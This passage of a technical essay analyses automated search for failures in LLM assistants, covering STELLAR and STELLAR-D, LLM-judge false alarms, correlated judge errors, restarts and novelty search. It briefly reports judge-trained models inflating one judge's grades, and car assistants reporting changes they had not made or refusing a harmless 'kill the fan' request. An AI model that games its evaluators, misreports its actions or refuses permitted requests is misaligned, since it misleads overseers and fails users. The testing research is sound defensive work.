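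STELLAR's advantage tended to be larger where failures were less common. On the chatbot GPT-OSS-120B, random search found 21 failures per run and STELLAR found 155. On BMW's navigation assistant with GPT-4o, random search found 103 and STELLAR found 152. This trend may not continue at failure rates of 0.1% or 0.01%. At 2%, a search usually finds its first failure within the first hundred tests and has at least 800 left to produce variations of it. At 0.1%, it may use all its tests without finding one. Any advantage would then have to come from the grades of passing answers, and none of these experiments tested whether it could.

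Such a test is feasible. If a system has a failure rate of 0.1% and each run consists of 1,000 tests, a search that gets no guidance from its score would find at least one failure in about 63% of runs. If a graded score raised this to 80%, a tester would need about 107 runs with each score to detect the difference reliably, by the standard calculation used earlier for comparing failure rates. That makes 214,000 tests in total, slightly fewer than Sorokin and colleagues ran for their first study. Six runs per method, as in that study, would be far too few to detect this difference.

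The pass/fail and graded searches would need the same starting requests, mutation rules and final judge. A third version could shuffle the grades among the passing requests. The shuffled grades would vary as much as the real ones but would not show which requests were close to failing. If the real grades did no better than the shuffled ones, they would be adding variety to the search without guiding it toward failures.

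## Local optima and judge errors in graded scores

Real grades can be worse for a search than randomly shuffled ones, because they can lead it consistently away from the failure, as in the trap function. Even a fine-grained score from 0 to 100 may measure the wrong thing, jump between nearly identical requests, or reward the judge's mistakes.

### A score that leads away from the failure

Suppose a tester wants to find out whether the car assistant ever invents a restaurant. A judge grades how well each reply fits the request, from 1 to 10, and the search looks for requests that lower the grade. The judge can't tell whether a place exists, so the tester looks up every restaurant on a map as a separate final check. The requests differ only in how many wishes the driver mentions, such as cuisine, rating or parking. The numbers are again invented.

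| Wishes in the request | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for fit | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Restaurant exists | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The assistant answers vague requests vaguely and gets low grades. Its replies fit better as the driver becomes more specific. But no real restaurant satisfies all six wishes, so the assistant makes one up and gets a perfect grade.

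Every step that lowers the grade leads away from the only failure. A hill climber that starts with four wishes or fewer ends at zero without testing six. Trying the seven requests in random order always finds the failure, after four tests on average. Using the map check as a pass/fail score would also work better than following the grade, because a climber that accepts ties would wander until it reached the failure, whatever its start. This would take 36 steps on average from zero, the worst start.

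Researchers call such a score deceptive. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that a fitness function can misdirect a search and keep it from its goal. In one of their examples, reused in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), a simulated robot in a maze scores better the closer it gets to the goal. Some dead ends bring the robot close without letting it through, so the search favours robots that drive into them and discards those that set off on the long way round. To avoid this, Lehman and Stanley rewarded new behaviour instead of progress towards the goal.

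A simpler precaution is to choose some of the tests at random, without using the score. This takes many tests when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 500 random tests have a 39% chance of finding a failure, compared with 63% for 1,000. Using half of a 1,000-test budget this way also leaves only 500 tests for the guided search.

A tester who knows of an old failure can also check the score in advance. They undo the failing request's features one at a time and see whether the score gets worse on the way back to an ordinary request. In the example above, the score would improve at every step, which would expose the problem. Passing this check shows only that the score suits failures like the old one, and the score may still mislead the search about others.

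### Small edits and large changes in score

A score can measure the right thing and still be a poor guide for a search. If nearly identical requests often get very different grades, a good grade for one is little reason to try similar ones.

The closest measurements come from prompt optimisation, in which a program rewrites a language model's instructions to make the model more accurate. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of searching for better prompts on three tasks. In Formula, the model turns descriptions of financial formulas into code; in FiNER, it labels items in financial text; and in AppWorld, it carries out jobs across several apps. For each task, they collected the prompts that had ranked among the best at some point in a search and compared every pair.

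They needed a distance between texts, so they used a model that turns each prompt into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. They then sorted the pairs into 15 groups by distance and calculated for each group:

γ(*d*) = half the average of (accuracy of one prompt − accuracy of the other)²

If similar prompts perform alike, γ is small at short distances and rises until it levels off. Zhu and colleagues fitted a curve to it:

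γ(*d*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁(1 − e^(−*d*/*a*))

Here *c*₀ is measurement noise, *c*₁ is how far the curve rises above that noise, and the range *a* determines how quickly the similarity between prompts' accuracies fades with distance. Without noise, the accuracies of two prompts at distance *d* would have a correlation of e^(−*d*/*a*).

| Task | Prompts | Range | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
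|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

(Zhu and colleagues describe the range as the distance at which accuracy becomes effectively uncorrelated. By their own formula, the correlation there is still 0.37.)

These correlations affect how much a search gains by choosing good parents. If scores are normally distributed and a parent scores two standard deviations better than average, its offspring will be about 1.1 standard deviations better at a correlation of 0.56, but only about 0.4 better at 0.18. Selection still helps on the two rugged tasks, but mainly when the edits are small.

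Ruggedness didn't determine which search method did best. Formula and AppWorld were equally rugged, but a different method did best on each. On every task, the three methods finished within two percentage points of one another.

All of this evidence comes from prompts that a search had optimised for accuracy, so it doesn't show how rugged the landscape is in a search for failures. The prompts were long, up to about 12,000 tokens, and each accuracy was an average over 90 to 1,000 tasks. A driver's request has at most a dozen words and usually gets a single grade. Changing one word therefore alters a much larger share of the request, and there are usually no other grades to average out an odd one, so the landscape for these requests could well be more rugged.

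*Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also studies prompts optimised for accuracy and reports that paraphrases with the same meaning often score very differently. It scores each prompt by the worst result among several paraphrases, which favours prompts that work however they are worded. A failure search could adapt this by averaging the grades of several paraphrases of a request. However, five paraphrases take five times as many tests, and the average can hide a single paraphrase that fails, so the tester must still check each one. Repeating the same request doesn't help with ruggedness, because the differences between similar texts remain even if the assistant always answers a given request the same way.

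A continuous score can also behave almost like a pass/fail one. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) examines algorithms written by language models and finds rugged landscapes with many local optima. On one task, most of the algorithms scored badly, a few scored close to the best, and none fell in between. The same gap could appear in a judge's grades, although these scores were for programs rather than test inputs.

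### When most reported failures are false alarms

So far the judge's grades have been accurate, if unhelpful. Judges also make mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of requests really fail, the judge detects 81% of those failures, and it wrongly fails 5% of acceptable replies. In 10,000 random tests, we would expect:

| | Judge reports a failure | Judge passes the reply | Total |
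|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Acceptable reply | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 576 | 9,424 | 10,000 |

Only 81 of the 576 reported failures are real, or about 14%. The judge is right about most replies, but there are 99 acceptable replies for every real failure, so a small share of them is enough to swamp the real failures. The share of reports that are real depends on both rates:

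| Requests that really fail | Real share, with 5% false alarms | Real share, with 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 95% |
| 1% | 14% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 14% |

With the same judge, the reports therefore become less trustworthy as the system improves. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a similar result from a human assessment by Riccio and Tonella, in which artificial inputs that made a system misbehave were more likely to be invalid when the system was good. The test inputs were at fault there, rather than a judge, but the arithmetic is the same.

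False alarms can also mislead a search on the plateau. With the rates in the example, a first population of twenty has a 64% chance of containing at least one false alarm and a 15% chance of containing a real failure that the judge detects. The search produces variations of any false alarm, just as it would of a real failure. If the judge wrongly flags some harmless habit, such as quoting prices, many of these variations will trigger the same mistake. The number of reported failures then rises, so the search appears to be working well.

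### How selection preserves judge errors

Some of the judge's errors are random, and a search picks out the ones that favour its goal, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose twenty requests deserve the same grade, but the judge's grades vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The lowest grade will then be about 1.9 points too low on average.

Zhu and colleagues had to correct for it when they used SAGE to improve a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, they tested new versions on users and adopted the one with the largest measured gain in the share of users who returned the next day, if there was any gain. Together the measured gains came to 29.4%. They then moved each gain towards the average for all 19 versions tested:

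adjusted gain = average + *b* × (measured gain − average), where *b* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the measurement uncertainty and τ is the estimated spread of the versions' true effects. In the last round, the measured gain was 6.53%, with an average of 1.02%, *s* = 3.07% and τ = 1.88%. That makes *b* about 0.27 and the adjusted gain about 2.5%. After this correction, the total was 13.2%, less than half the original figure.

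The simplest remedy in a failure search is to grade the most promising requests again and use only the new grades. This removes errors that raised scores by chance, but not the ones the judge makes every time.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, shows how a search can settle on such an error. The experiment used best-of-N selection without training, generating several candidates and keeping those with the best scores. One language model wrote solutions to four small Python tasks, eight at a time for twelve rounds, and the best two in each round seeded the next. Half of the score came from tests that the search could use, and half from G-Eval, a ready-made judge in a widely used evaluation package, running on Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel also ran hidden tests, whose results were not used in the search.

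On a task about merging intervals that overlap or touch, the judge was badly wrong. In one run, 90 of the 96 candidates got an overall score of at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests, and in another, 93 of 96 did. They merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4, although the two don't touch. The visible tests didn't include such a case, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for giving a perfect score. On a task about reading durations, 37 and 41 candidates scored well but failed, although both runs ended with correct code. On the other two tasks, the model wrote correct code from the start, so the search had no errors to keep.

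The error on the interval task appeared in the first round, so selection didn't create it, but selection also failed to remove it. When Gozel used a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, only 4 of the 96 candidates got a high score despite failing, and the run ended with correct code. The smaller model also solved the task itself in all three attempts, while the larger one succeeded in only one of three. This comparison rests on a single run with the smaller judge, but it suggests that selection removes errors the judge recognises and keeps those the judge would make itself. In a search for failures, a judge that makes the same errors as the model being tested would pass the faulty answers, and the search would discard them.

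Gozel also tested a remedy called commit-first judging, in which the judge solves the task before seeing any candidates and then compares each one with its own solution. On the interval task, no candidate got past the judge in either run. On the duration task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of candidates that got past it rose from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. A tester can estimate this risk beforehand by having the judge solve some tasks and running hidden tests on its answers, which cost Gozel a few pence per judge. The evidence covers only four small tasks and one family of judge models, and the method needs tasks with answers that a tester can check.

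### Judges that look reliable overall

A tester might hope to avoid such trouble by validating the judge first, but the usual measure can be misleading. In the study by Landesberg, GPT-5's grades had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg then used the grades to choose the best of four replies to each request and measured how much of the possible improvement this achieved:

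recovery = (average for the judge's choices − average for random choices) / (average for the best choices − average for random choices)

The result was only 21%. Scores varied mostly between requests, since some requests get poor replies from every model. The judge could recognise those requests, but among replies to the same request its correlation with the reference scores fell to 0.27. Adding obviously bad replies to the data raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge better at close decisions. Five judges tested on a smaller sample recovered between 19% and 69%.

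Like Gozel's experiment, this concerns selection rather than training, and it covers only a single choice by a fixed judge. A failure search can also use the differences between requests, which the judge detected better. However, as the search closes in on one kind of request, its candidates become more alike, and it depends more on close decisions. A tester should therefore validate the judge on pairs of similar requests. This requires reference scores for the cases where people may find it hardest to agree.

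### Judge errors in trained models

Training can build a judge's preferences into a model. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) trained six versions of a small language model for voice assistants that reason in writing while they listen and speak. The training used material or rewards meant to raise the model's grades from one judge. When the models reasoned during the conversation, that judge gave all six, and the untrained model, grades up to 8.4% higher, while a second judge from a different model family gave all seven lower grades. Hiding the written reasoning from the first judge removed most of the advantage for six of the seven.

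Li and Shi also had a checklist of 688 factual requirements for what the assistant should say aloud. Every judge-trained version met fewer of them when it was reasoning. The deficit disappeared when they retrained the model to say every important point aloud. This is evidence about training, but it also shows how a second judge can expose an error. Li and Shi still needed the checklist to decide which judge to believe.

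*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) also studied trained models, but its results don't show that training taught them to fool a judge. The study repeated an earlier evaluation on 421 coding problems, using a base model and two trained versions, one with rewards from running tests and the other with rewards from a judge. In the original run, under 1% of the trained models' answers were invalid Python. In the repeat, 63% of the test-trained model's answers and 67% of the judge-trained model's were invalid, mostly because of mismatched closing brackets. The cause is unknown because records of the original model files and settings are missing.

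The judge hardly registered the damage. For the judge-trained version, the share of problems on which it accepted at least one of 32 answers fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. With 128 answers per problem, the results depended heavily on the check:

| Check | Problems with at least one accepted answer |
|---|---|
| Judge | 96.44% |
| Judge, and the code is valid Python | 66.51% |
| Running tests | 28.27% |

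(The last figure is probably too low. Some of the problems didn't state the function name that the tests expected, and supplying the names in a separate run greatly raised the base model's results.)

The number of attempts is part of the explanation. Even if all 128 answers to a problem are bad, a judge will accept the problem if it is wrong about just one of them. False alarms build up in the same way during a failure search. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies has a 99.9% chance of reporting at least one failure among 128 of them.

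### Pass/fail errors and grading errors

Returning to a binary score would change the kind of error without solving the problem. Fetanat's judge already gave only correct/incorrect verdicts, and a run in which Gozel cut the judge's score to two values still ended with faulty code and a perfect score.

A binary judge can make only one kind of mistake, putting a reply on the wrong side of the pass/fail line. In a search, this mistake has the largest possible effect, because an acceptable reply marked as a failure gets the same score as a real failure. A graded judge may score the same reply only slightly too low, so a request that produces a worse reply can still rank ahead of it. But a graded judge can also put two acceptable replies in the wrong order, and a search compares acceptable replies constantly. Sorokin and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini about equally accurate in both modes. For judges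 like this, the better choice depends on whether the order among acceptable replies helps the search enough to outweigh the extra mistakes.

### Checking the failures a search reports

Judge errors are another reason to keep the final verdict separate from the score that guides the search. Otherwise, the same error can lead the search to a request and then confirm it as a failure. The easiest safeguard to add is a second judge. If two judges with the error rates above erred independently, both would flag about 66 real failures and 25 false alarms in 10,000 tests, so 73% of the failures reported by both would be real.

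But language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. On one dataset, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and Kohli used a standard formula to convert this into a number of independent votes:

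effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the two judges' errors in our example had a correlation of 0.39, both would flag about 72 real failures and 209 false alarms, so only 26% of the reports would be real.

Studies differ on how much a panel helps. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on every dataset. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which tests judges on product data, 21 judge set-ups carried only about as much information as 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each of them. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from another family gives a better second opinion. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family or prompt style didn't eliminate shared errors.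 *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with more than 6,000 human labels, found that false alarms inflated the reported number of unsafe answers, especially under heavy sampling. It also found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong.

Checks that don't rely on a judge's opinion avoid many of these shared errors. Code can be checked with a hidden test or the syntax check that Fetanat recommends, and the car assistant's answers can be checked against the map. Each check covers only part of what matters, because valid code can be wrong and a real restaurant can be the wrong one. The checks can also be faulty. Two of Gozel's 13 hidden tests required something that the task description didn't, although removing them didn't change the number of high-scoring failures.

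Repeating a test is less useful for this purpose than it seems. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) looks for failures by editing a text in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, usually none. People checked 967 of the reported failures and found that 62% were real. The researchers also ran the failing tests ten times in all, and 21% of real failures and 23% of false alarms recurred in every run. Among false alarms caused by a bad edit, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul", 46% recurred in every run. Repetition can show that a result is stable, but a stable result can still be wrong, because a judge or a faulty test can produce the same error each time.

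The remaining option is to have people read the reports. In our example, 1,000 random tests would produce about 58 reports, eight of them real, and reading them at two minutes each would take about two hours. If people read them only at the end, the search may have used most of its budget on variations of a false alarm. It is better for someone to check each new kind of failure when it first appears.

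Testers also can't find the failures that the judge missed by reading the reports. In the example, 19 of the 9,424 passing replies are real failures, so a tester would have to read about 500 of them, on average, to find one. Starting with the lowest-graded passing replies could reduce the reading, if low grades do mark replies that are close to failing.

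## Restarts, archives and diversity

A tester whose search has found nothing for a while can restart it from different inputs. Whether this helps depends on why the search stalled.

### What a restart costs

Suppose a run of *T* tests finds a failure with probability *q*. A tester who repeats whole runs until one succeeds needs 1/*q* runs on average, or about *T*/*q* tests. With runs of 200 tests and a 10% chance of success, that is about 2,000 tests.

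Those figures could describe a hill climber on a landscape with local optima, where one start in ten leads to a failure within 200 tests. Without restarts, the other nine searches would never succeed. The climber can also stop as soon as no neighbour is better. If that takes 60 tests, it uses an average of 9 × 60 = 540 tests on bad starts and at most 200 on the good one, for an average total of at most 740. If only one input in 100,000 fails, random search would need 100,000 tests on average.

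If the landscape is flat and each test fails with probability 0.0001 wherever the search is, a run of 200 tests finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 0.02. *T*/*q* is then about 10,000, the same as for random trial. The length of the runs makes no difference, because a run ends at its first failure. With a failure rate of *p*, it therefore uses *q*/*p* tests on average, or 1/*p* tests per failure found, for any *T*. Random restarts therefore help against local optima but not against plateaus.

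On a plateau, restarts can at most undo the search's own inefficiency. In the earlier example of clustered failures, a small-step walk needed about 7,600 tests, while random draws needed about 5,000. Restarting the walk after every test would turn it into random search and save about 2,600 tests, but no more.

### When to give up on a run

*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) cites a general condition that restarts help if, after some number of unsuccessful tests, the expected remaining time is longer than that of a fresh run. On a plateau these two times are always equal, because the tests so far have brought the search no closer to a failure. At a local optimum that the climber can't leave, the remaining time is infinite.

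Lorenz also gives a quick check. Restarts help if the median run takes less than half as long as the average run. Suppose half of all runs succeed within 100 tests, but the average is 600 because a few take thousands. If the tester restarts after every 100 tests, each run has a 50% chance of success, so the average drops to at most 200 tests. On a plateau, the median is about 69% of the average, and restarting makes no difference.

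Restarting too early can be much worse than not restarting. If every run needs 300 tests to find a failure, a tester who restarts after 200 will never find one.

Choosing the best cutoff requires knowing how long successful runs take, but a tester who hasn't yet found a failure has no successful runs to measure. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a schedule that doesn't require this knowledge. It specifies each run's length in a unit chosen beforehand.

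The first run has length 1. At each step after that, the schedule repeats the whole sequence of run lengths so far, then adds a run twice as long as the longest. The sequence is 1, 1, 2 after one step and 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 after two.

The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. Each length gets eight units of time in total, so the schedule spends a fair share of its time on whichever length suits the problem. The expected time is at most a logarithmic factor worse than with the best fixed cutoff, and no other schedule that works without knowing the run times can improve on this by more than a constant factor. That logarithmic factor can still matter. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) points out that the schedule can be slower than not restarting, for instance when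 every run takes the same time.

The guarantee assumes that runs are independent and have the same distribution of run times, that the program recognises success, and that the number of runs is unlimited. A failure search may break several of these assumptions, because the judge can raise false alarms and the budget is often small. If the unit is one generation of 20 requests, the first 15 runs use 640 tests and the longest has only 160. A search that needs 200 tests to reach a failure wouldn't get a long enough run until after 1,280 tests, more than the whole budget in the STELLAR experiments.

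Luby's schedule seems to work well in practice when the budget is large enough. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) uses a language model to search for control policies, the rules a controller uses to choose its actions. The researchers simulated different schedules using run times from their experiments. Luby's schedule was, on average, within 1.3 reward points of the best possible allocation at every budget up to 160 iterations. It overtook restarting every five iterations after about 10 iterations, and restarting every 30 after about 50.

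A tester can also make several short runs and put the remaining time into the most promising one. *A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy* (2016) studies this method, with initial runs whose lengths are either equal or follow Luby's sequence. With a budget of 1,000 tests, one might make ten runs of 40 tests and give the best run the other 600. But if the score is pass/fail and no run has found a failure, all ten tie, and the tester has to pick one at random.

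### Choosing where to start again

An informed restart uses earlier results or other knowledge to choose the new starting inputs. Ways of doing this differ in what they need from the judge.

| New starting inputs | Information used | Enough to have pass/fail verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Grades of passing inputs | No |
| Inputs that made another model fail | A list of old failures | Yes |
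| Inputs unlike any tested so far | A distance between inputs | Yes |
| Tied inputs found on the plateau, chosen at random | Which inputs tie | Yes |
| Tied inputs with the best neighbours | Grades of the neighbours | No |

Near misses are the obvious starting points when grades are available. If 0.1% of random requests fail but 1% of requests close to a near miss do, starting from near misses cuts the average search from 1,000 tests to 100. If near misses are no closer to failure than other requests, the tester gains nothing and tests a narrower range of requests. It is hard to tell which is true without some failures to compare.

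Starting a search from questions that other models failed doesn't require graded scores. When Khairy and colleagues reused questions that a weaker model had failed, the strongest model also failed about one in five. At that rate, a first population of twenty such questions would contain at least one failure about 99% of the time, if the failures were independent. This method can only find failures that the models share, so it makes sense to include some random starts as well.

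### Neutral moves across a plateau

A search can also stay on the plateau and explore it by moving between tied inputs. Of the two methods with a memory that Marmion and colleagues tested, one picks a remembered input at random. The other, VEGAS, gives each tied input a priority:

priority = average reward + *C* × √(log *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of neighbours tested around all the tied inputs, and *n* is the number tested around this one. The reward is higher if an input's neighbours have scored better than the other inputs' neighbours. The formula has the same form as the scoreboard Khairy and colleagues used for their questions about meetings, with an added factor *C* that controls how strongly the search favours inputs with few tested neighbours.

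All the methods in the comparison restarted from a random input whenever they got stuck, including a hill climber that never accepted ties. The two methods with a memory still did significantly better than that climber in 10 of the 12 settings. So where a plateau has exits to better scores, exploring it can work better than restarting at random.

VEGAS was significantly better than choosing among the tied inputs at random in only four of the 12 settings, though it was never significantly worse. In the main comparison *C* was 100, which makes the second term so large that VEGAS nearly always picks one of the inputs with the fewest tested neighbours. The rewards mainly decide between inputs with similar numbers of tested neighbours. Part of VEGAS's advantage may therefore come from spreading tests evenly, which a tester can also do with pass/fail verdicts.

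But these landscapes were much less flat than a pass/fail one. An average input tied with about 21 of its 64 neighbours in the flattest setting, and with between five and six in the least flat. When scoring is pass/fail and failures are rare, a passing input usually ties with all of its neighbours, so a memory can only prevent repeats.

### Distance from earlier tests

When failures lie close together, inputs near a passing test are likely to pass too, so it makes sense to test somewhere else. A search can then use distance from earlier tests instead of a fitness function. Adaptive random testing works this way, spreading its tests over the possible inputs.

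For example, suppose an input is a number between 0 and 1, and the failing inputs form a strip of width 0.1 in an unknown place. Random tests need ten attempts on average to hit the strip. Ten evenly spaced tests are certain to hit it, and trying them in random order takes 5.5 attempts on average. Spacing therefore cuts the average number of attempts almost in half, much as avoiding repeats does in the needle problem. It can't reduce the number much further, because each passing test rules out only the strip positions that would have included it.

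How many tests adaptive random testing saves depends on the failure pattern. In the point patterns that *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes, a passing test gives almost no information about nearby inputs, so choosing tests far from earlier ones works no better than choosing them at random.

A search for varied English requests depends on how the tester measures the distance between them. Two requests that differ by one "hm" have almost the same meaning, so a measure based on meaning gives the search little reason to test the second. If filler words confuse the assistant, the search will keep moving away from the change that causes the failures.

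### Rewarding new behaviour

Novelty search measures distance between the system's behaviours instead of its inputs. Lehman and Stanley score each new behaviour *x* by its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours already seen:

novelty = (dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)) / *k*

The comparison covers the current population and an archive of behaviours whose novelty exceeded a set threshold when the search found them. The search then picks parents by novelty instead of fitness and uses the verdict only to decide when to stop, so a pass/fail judge is enough.

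For the car assistant, a tester might describe behaviour by the reply's language, the number of places returned and whether the assistant asks a question. A hundred requests that each get one restaurant and an offer of directions all count as the same behaviour. The German reply to "Schau me please a bar" would count as different, even if the judge had passed it, and the search would try more requests like that one.

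Lehman and Stanley consider novelty search best suited to problems where the fitness function is misleading, behaviour can be described in an intuitive way, and the system can do only a limited number of different things. With that limit, many inputs produce the same behaviour, so a search for new behaviours doesn't have to try every input. A language model can word its replies in countless ways, so if the tester measures novelty by wording, the search may never run out of new but acceptable replies.

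The description of behaviour can also leave out what makes an output a failure. A description that records a restaurant's name, cuisine and rating doesn't distinguish an invented restaurant from a real one, so the search doesn't favour requests that produce invented ones. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) likewise stresses that, although novelty search needs no fitness gradient, its success depends directly on how the designer characterises behaviour.

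According to *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (2022), novelty search behaves in the long run like uniform random sampling of behaviours, which differs from random sampling of inputs. If 999 requests in 1,000 get an ordinary reply, random requests will rarely produce anything else, while novelty search will produce rare behaviours more often. It can therefore beat random trial on a flat pass/fail score, but only if there are unusual behaviours on the way to the failure and the novelty measure detects them.

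Novelty search is less good at following up what it finds. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) notes that when the search comes close to an optimum, it may not move towards that optimum until it has exhausted the rest of the search space. This is a reason to combine novelty with a graded fitness score if one is available.

### STELLAR-D: distance as a second goal

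In September 2026, Sorokin and colleagues published STELLAR-D, an extension of STELLAR that combines these ideas. It keeps STELLAR's genetic search and its way of building requests, and adds three parts.

The archive stores a failing request only if its distance in meaning from every request already there is more than 0.2. Sorokin and colleagues chose this threshold after trying values from 0 to 1.

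STELLAR-D also treats distance from the archive as a search goal, alongside the scores for the reply. It combines these goals with Pareto ranking, in which one request beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A passing request that is very different from all known failures can therefore survive together with a failing one that closely resembles them.

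The last addition, repopulation, is a partial restart. In each generation, the program replaces some of the worst requests with new ones. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one furthest from the archive. This distance depends only on the text of a request, so the assistant doesn't have to answer the rejected candidates.

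(The paper's abstract describes the archive as containing generated tests, but its algorithm adds only failures.)

On a plateau, the archive is empty until the search finds its first failure, so there is nothing to measure distance from. Until then, neither the distance goal nor the greedy choice of replacements can distinguish between requests. That leaves only the random replacements, which make the search more like random trial. An archive that also included passing tests would provide distances starting with the second test, as in adaptive random testing.

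Sorokin and colleagues ran the two new versions, the original STELLAR and the unguided baselines on 18 combinations of system and language model. Each method had six runs of two hours per combination. They report more than a million tests in over 48 days. (They also report about 900 tests per run, which would give only about 520,000 for the 576 runs in the main comparison, so the total may include preliminary experiments.)

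The table shows the average number of failures per run, averaged across the models for each system.

| System under test | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | T-wise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots (safety) | 207 | 115 | 120 | 83 | 77 |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 89 | 91 | 48 | 50 |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 143 | 147 | 122 | 125 |
| Car controls, open-source | 90 | 56 | 50 | 57 | 25 |

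On all four systems, both diversified versions found fewer failures than STELLAR but more than random search. On BMW's prototype for car controls, they found 149 and 147 failures per run, barely more than the 144 found by random search.

(Sorokin and colleagues write that the gap between STELLAR and the diversified versions was not statistically significant for the chatbots. That is hard to square with their own figures. On GPT-4o, for example, STELLAR found 216 failures with a standard deviation of 17, and STELLAR-D found 96 with a standard deviation of 9.)

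### More failures or more kinds of failure

A tester who finds 207 failures may have found anywhere from one problem to 207. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods and used a clustering program to group those with similar requests and replies. For each method, they then calculated the share of groups that contained at least one of its failures.

| System under test | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | T-wise | Random |
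|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots (safety) | 50% | 60% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 84% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 94% | 98% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 47% | 47% | 50% | 28% | 54% |
| Car controls, BMW | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Average | 72% | 77% | 78% | 73% | 78% |

STELLAR-DS covered more groups than STELLAR on every system. On average, it covered as many groups as random search, and it found more failures on most systems. The number of failures is a poor measure of their variety. On the open-source car controls, for example, T-wise testing found more than twice as many failures as random search but covered only about half as many groups.

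These percentages come from samples of equal size. For each combination and run, Sorokin and colleagues randomly drew the same number of failures from each method, equal to the smallest number any method had found, and repeated the draw 20 times. This is a fair way to compare how varied a typical handful of each method's failures is. It doesn't show how many kinds of failure each method found in its whole run, which can be a very different measure.

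The finding that diversified search covers more kinds of failure than STELLAR holds for equal numbers of failures. With all its failures included, STELLAR might have covered as many kinds or more. Suppose a system can fail in ten ways. Random search finds 20 failures, each equally likely to be of any kind, and so covers about nine kinds. A guided search finds 150 failures, of which 135 are of one kind and 15 are spread randomly over the other nine, and so covers between eight and nine kinds. But in a random sample of 20 of the guided search's failures, we would expect only about three kinds.

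Comparing samples of equal size is still right for a team that has time to read only 50 reports, but a team that sorts its failures automatically before reading them would care more about the whole run.

The groups are also only a rough guide to what needs fixing. For BMW's car controls with GPT-5, an expert read 20 tests from each group and had some related groups merged, which left six types of failure. The most common was carrying out only part of a request. In others, the assistant changed something the driver hadn't mentioned, or reported a change it hadn't made. The rarest type was refusing a harmless request. The assistant told a driver who wanted to "kill the fan" that it couldn't answer, probably because "kill" sounded dangerous. Missing this type altogether would barely change a search's total count of failures.

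### Separating restarts from distance

The study doesn't show whether the distance goal or the repopulation made the failures more varied, because both diversified versions have both parts and STELLAR has neither. The design isolates only the choice between random and greedy replacements. That choice made little difference, with average coverage of 77% and 78%, and the random version did slightly better on the chatbots.

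Two more versions would complete the comparison, one with only the distance goal and one with only repopulation. With six two-hour runs of each version on each of the 18 combinations, they would take another 18 days. The results would be useful because repopulation with random requests is much simpler and doesn't require a measure of distance. Repopulation might also explain most of the loss in failures, since a random replacement is usually less likely to fail than a variation of a known failure.

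### When random sampling covers more

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) had already tested a similar combination on systems where it is easier to measure how well a search covers the failures. They used a simulated car that parks itself and a program that recognises handwritten digits. In the parking tests, a pedestrian crosses the car's path, and the search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian sets off. The two goals are to minimise the distance between the car and the pedestrian and to maximise the car's speed at their closest point.

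They first tested every point on a regular grid covering all possible inputs, to map the failing regions. They then measured the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure that a search had found. A low average means that the search found failures throughout the failing regions, not just in one corner.

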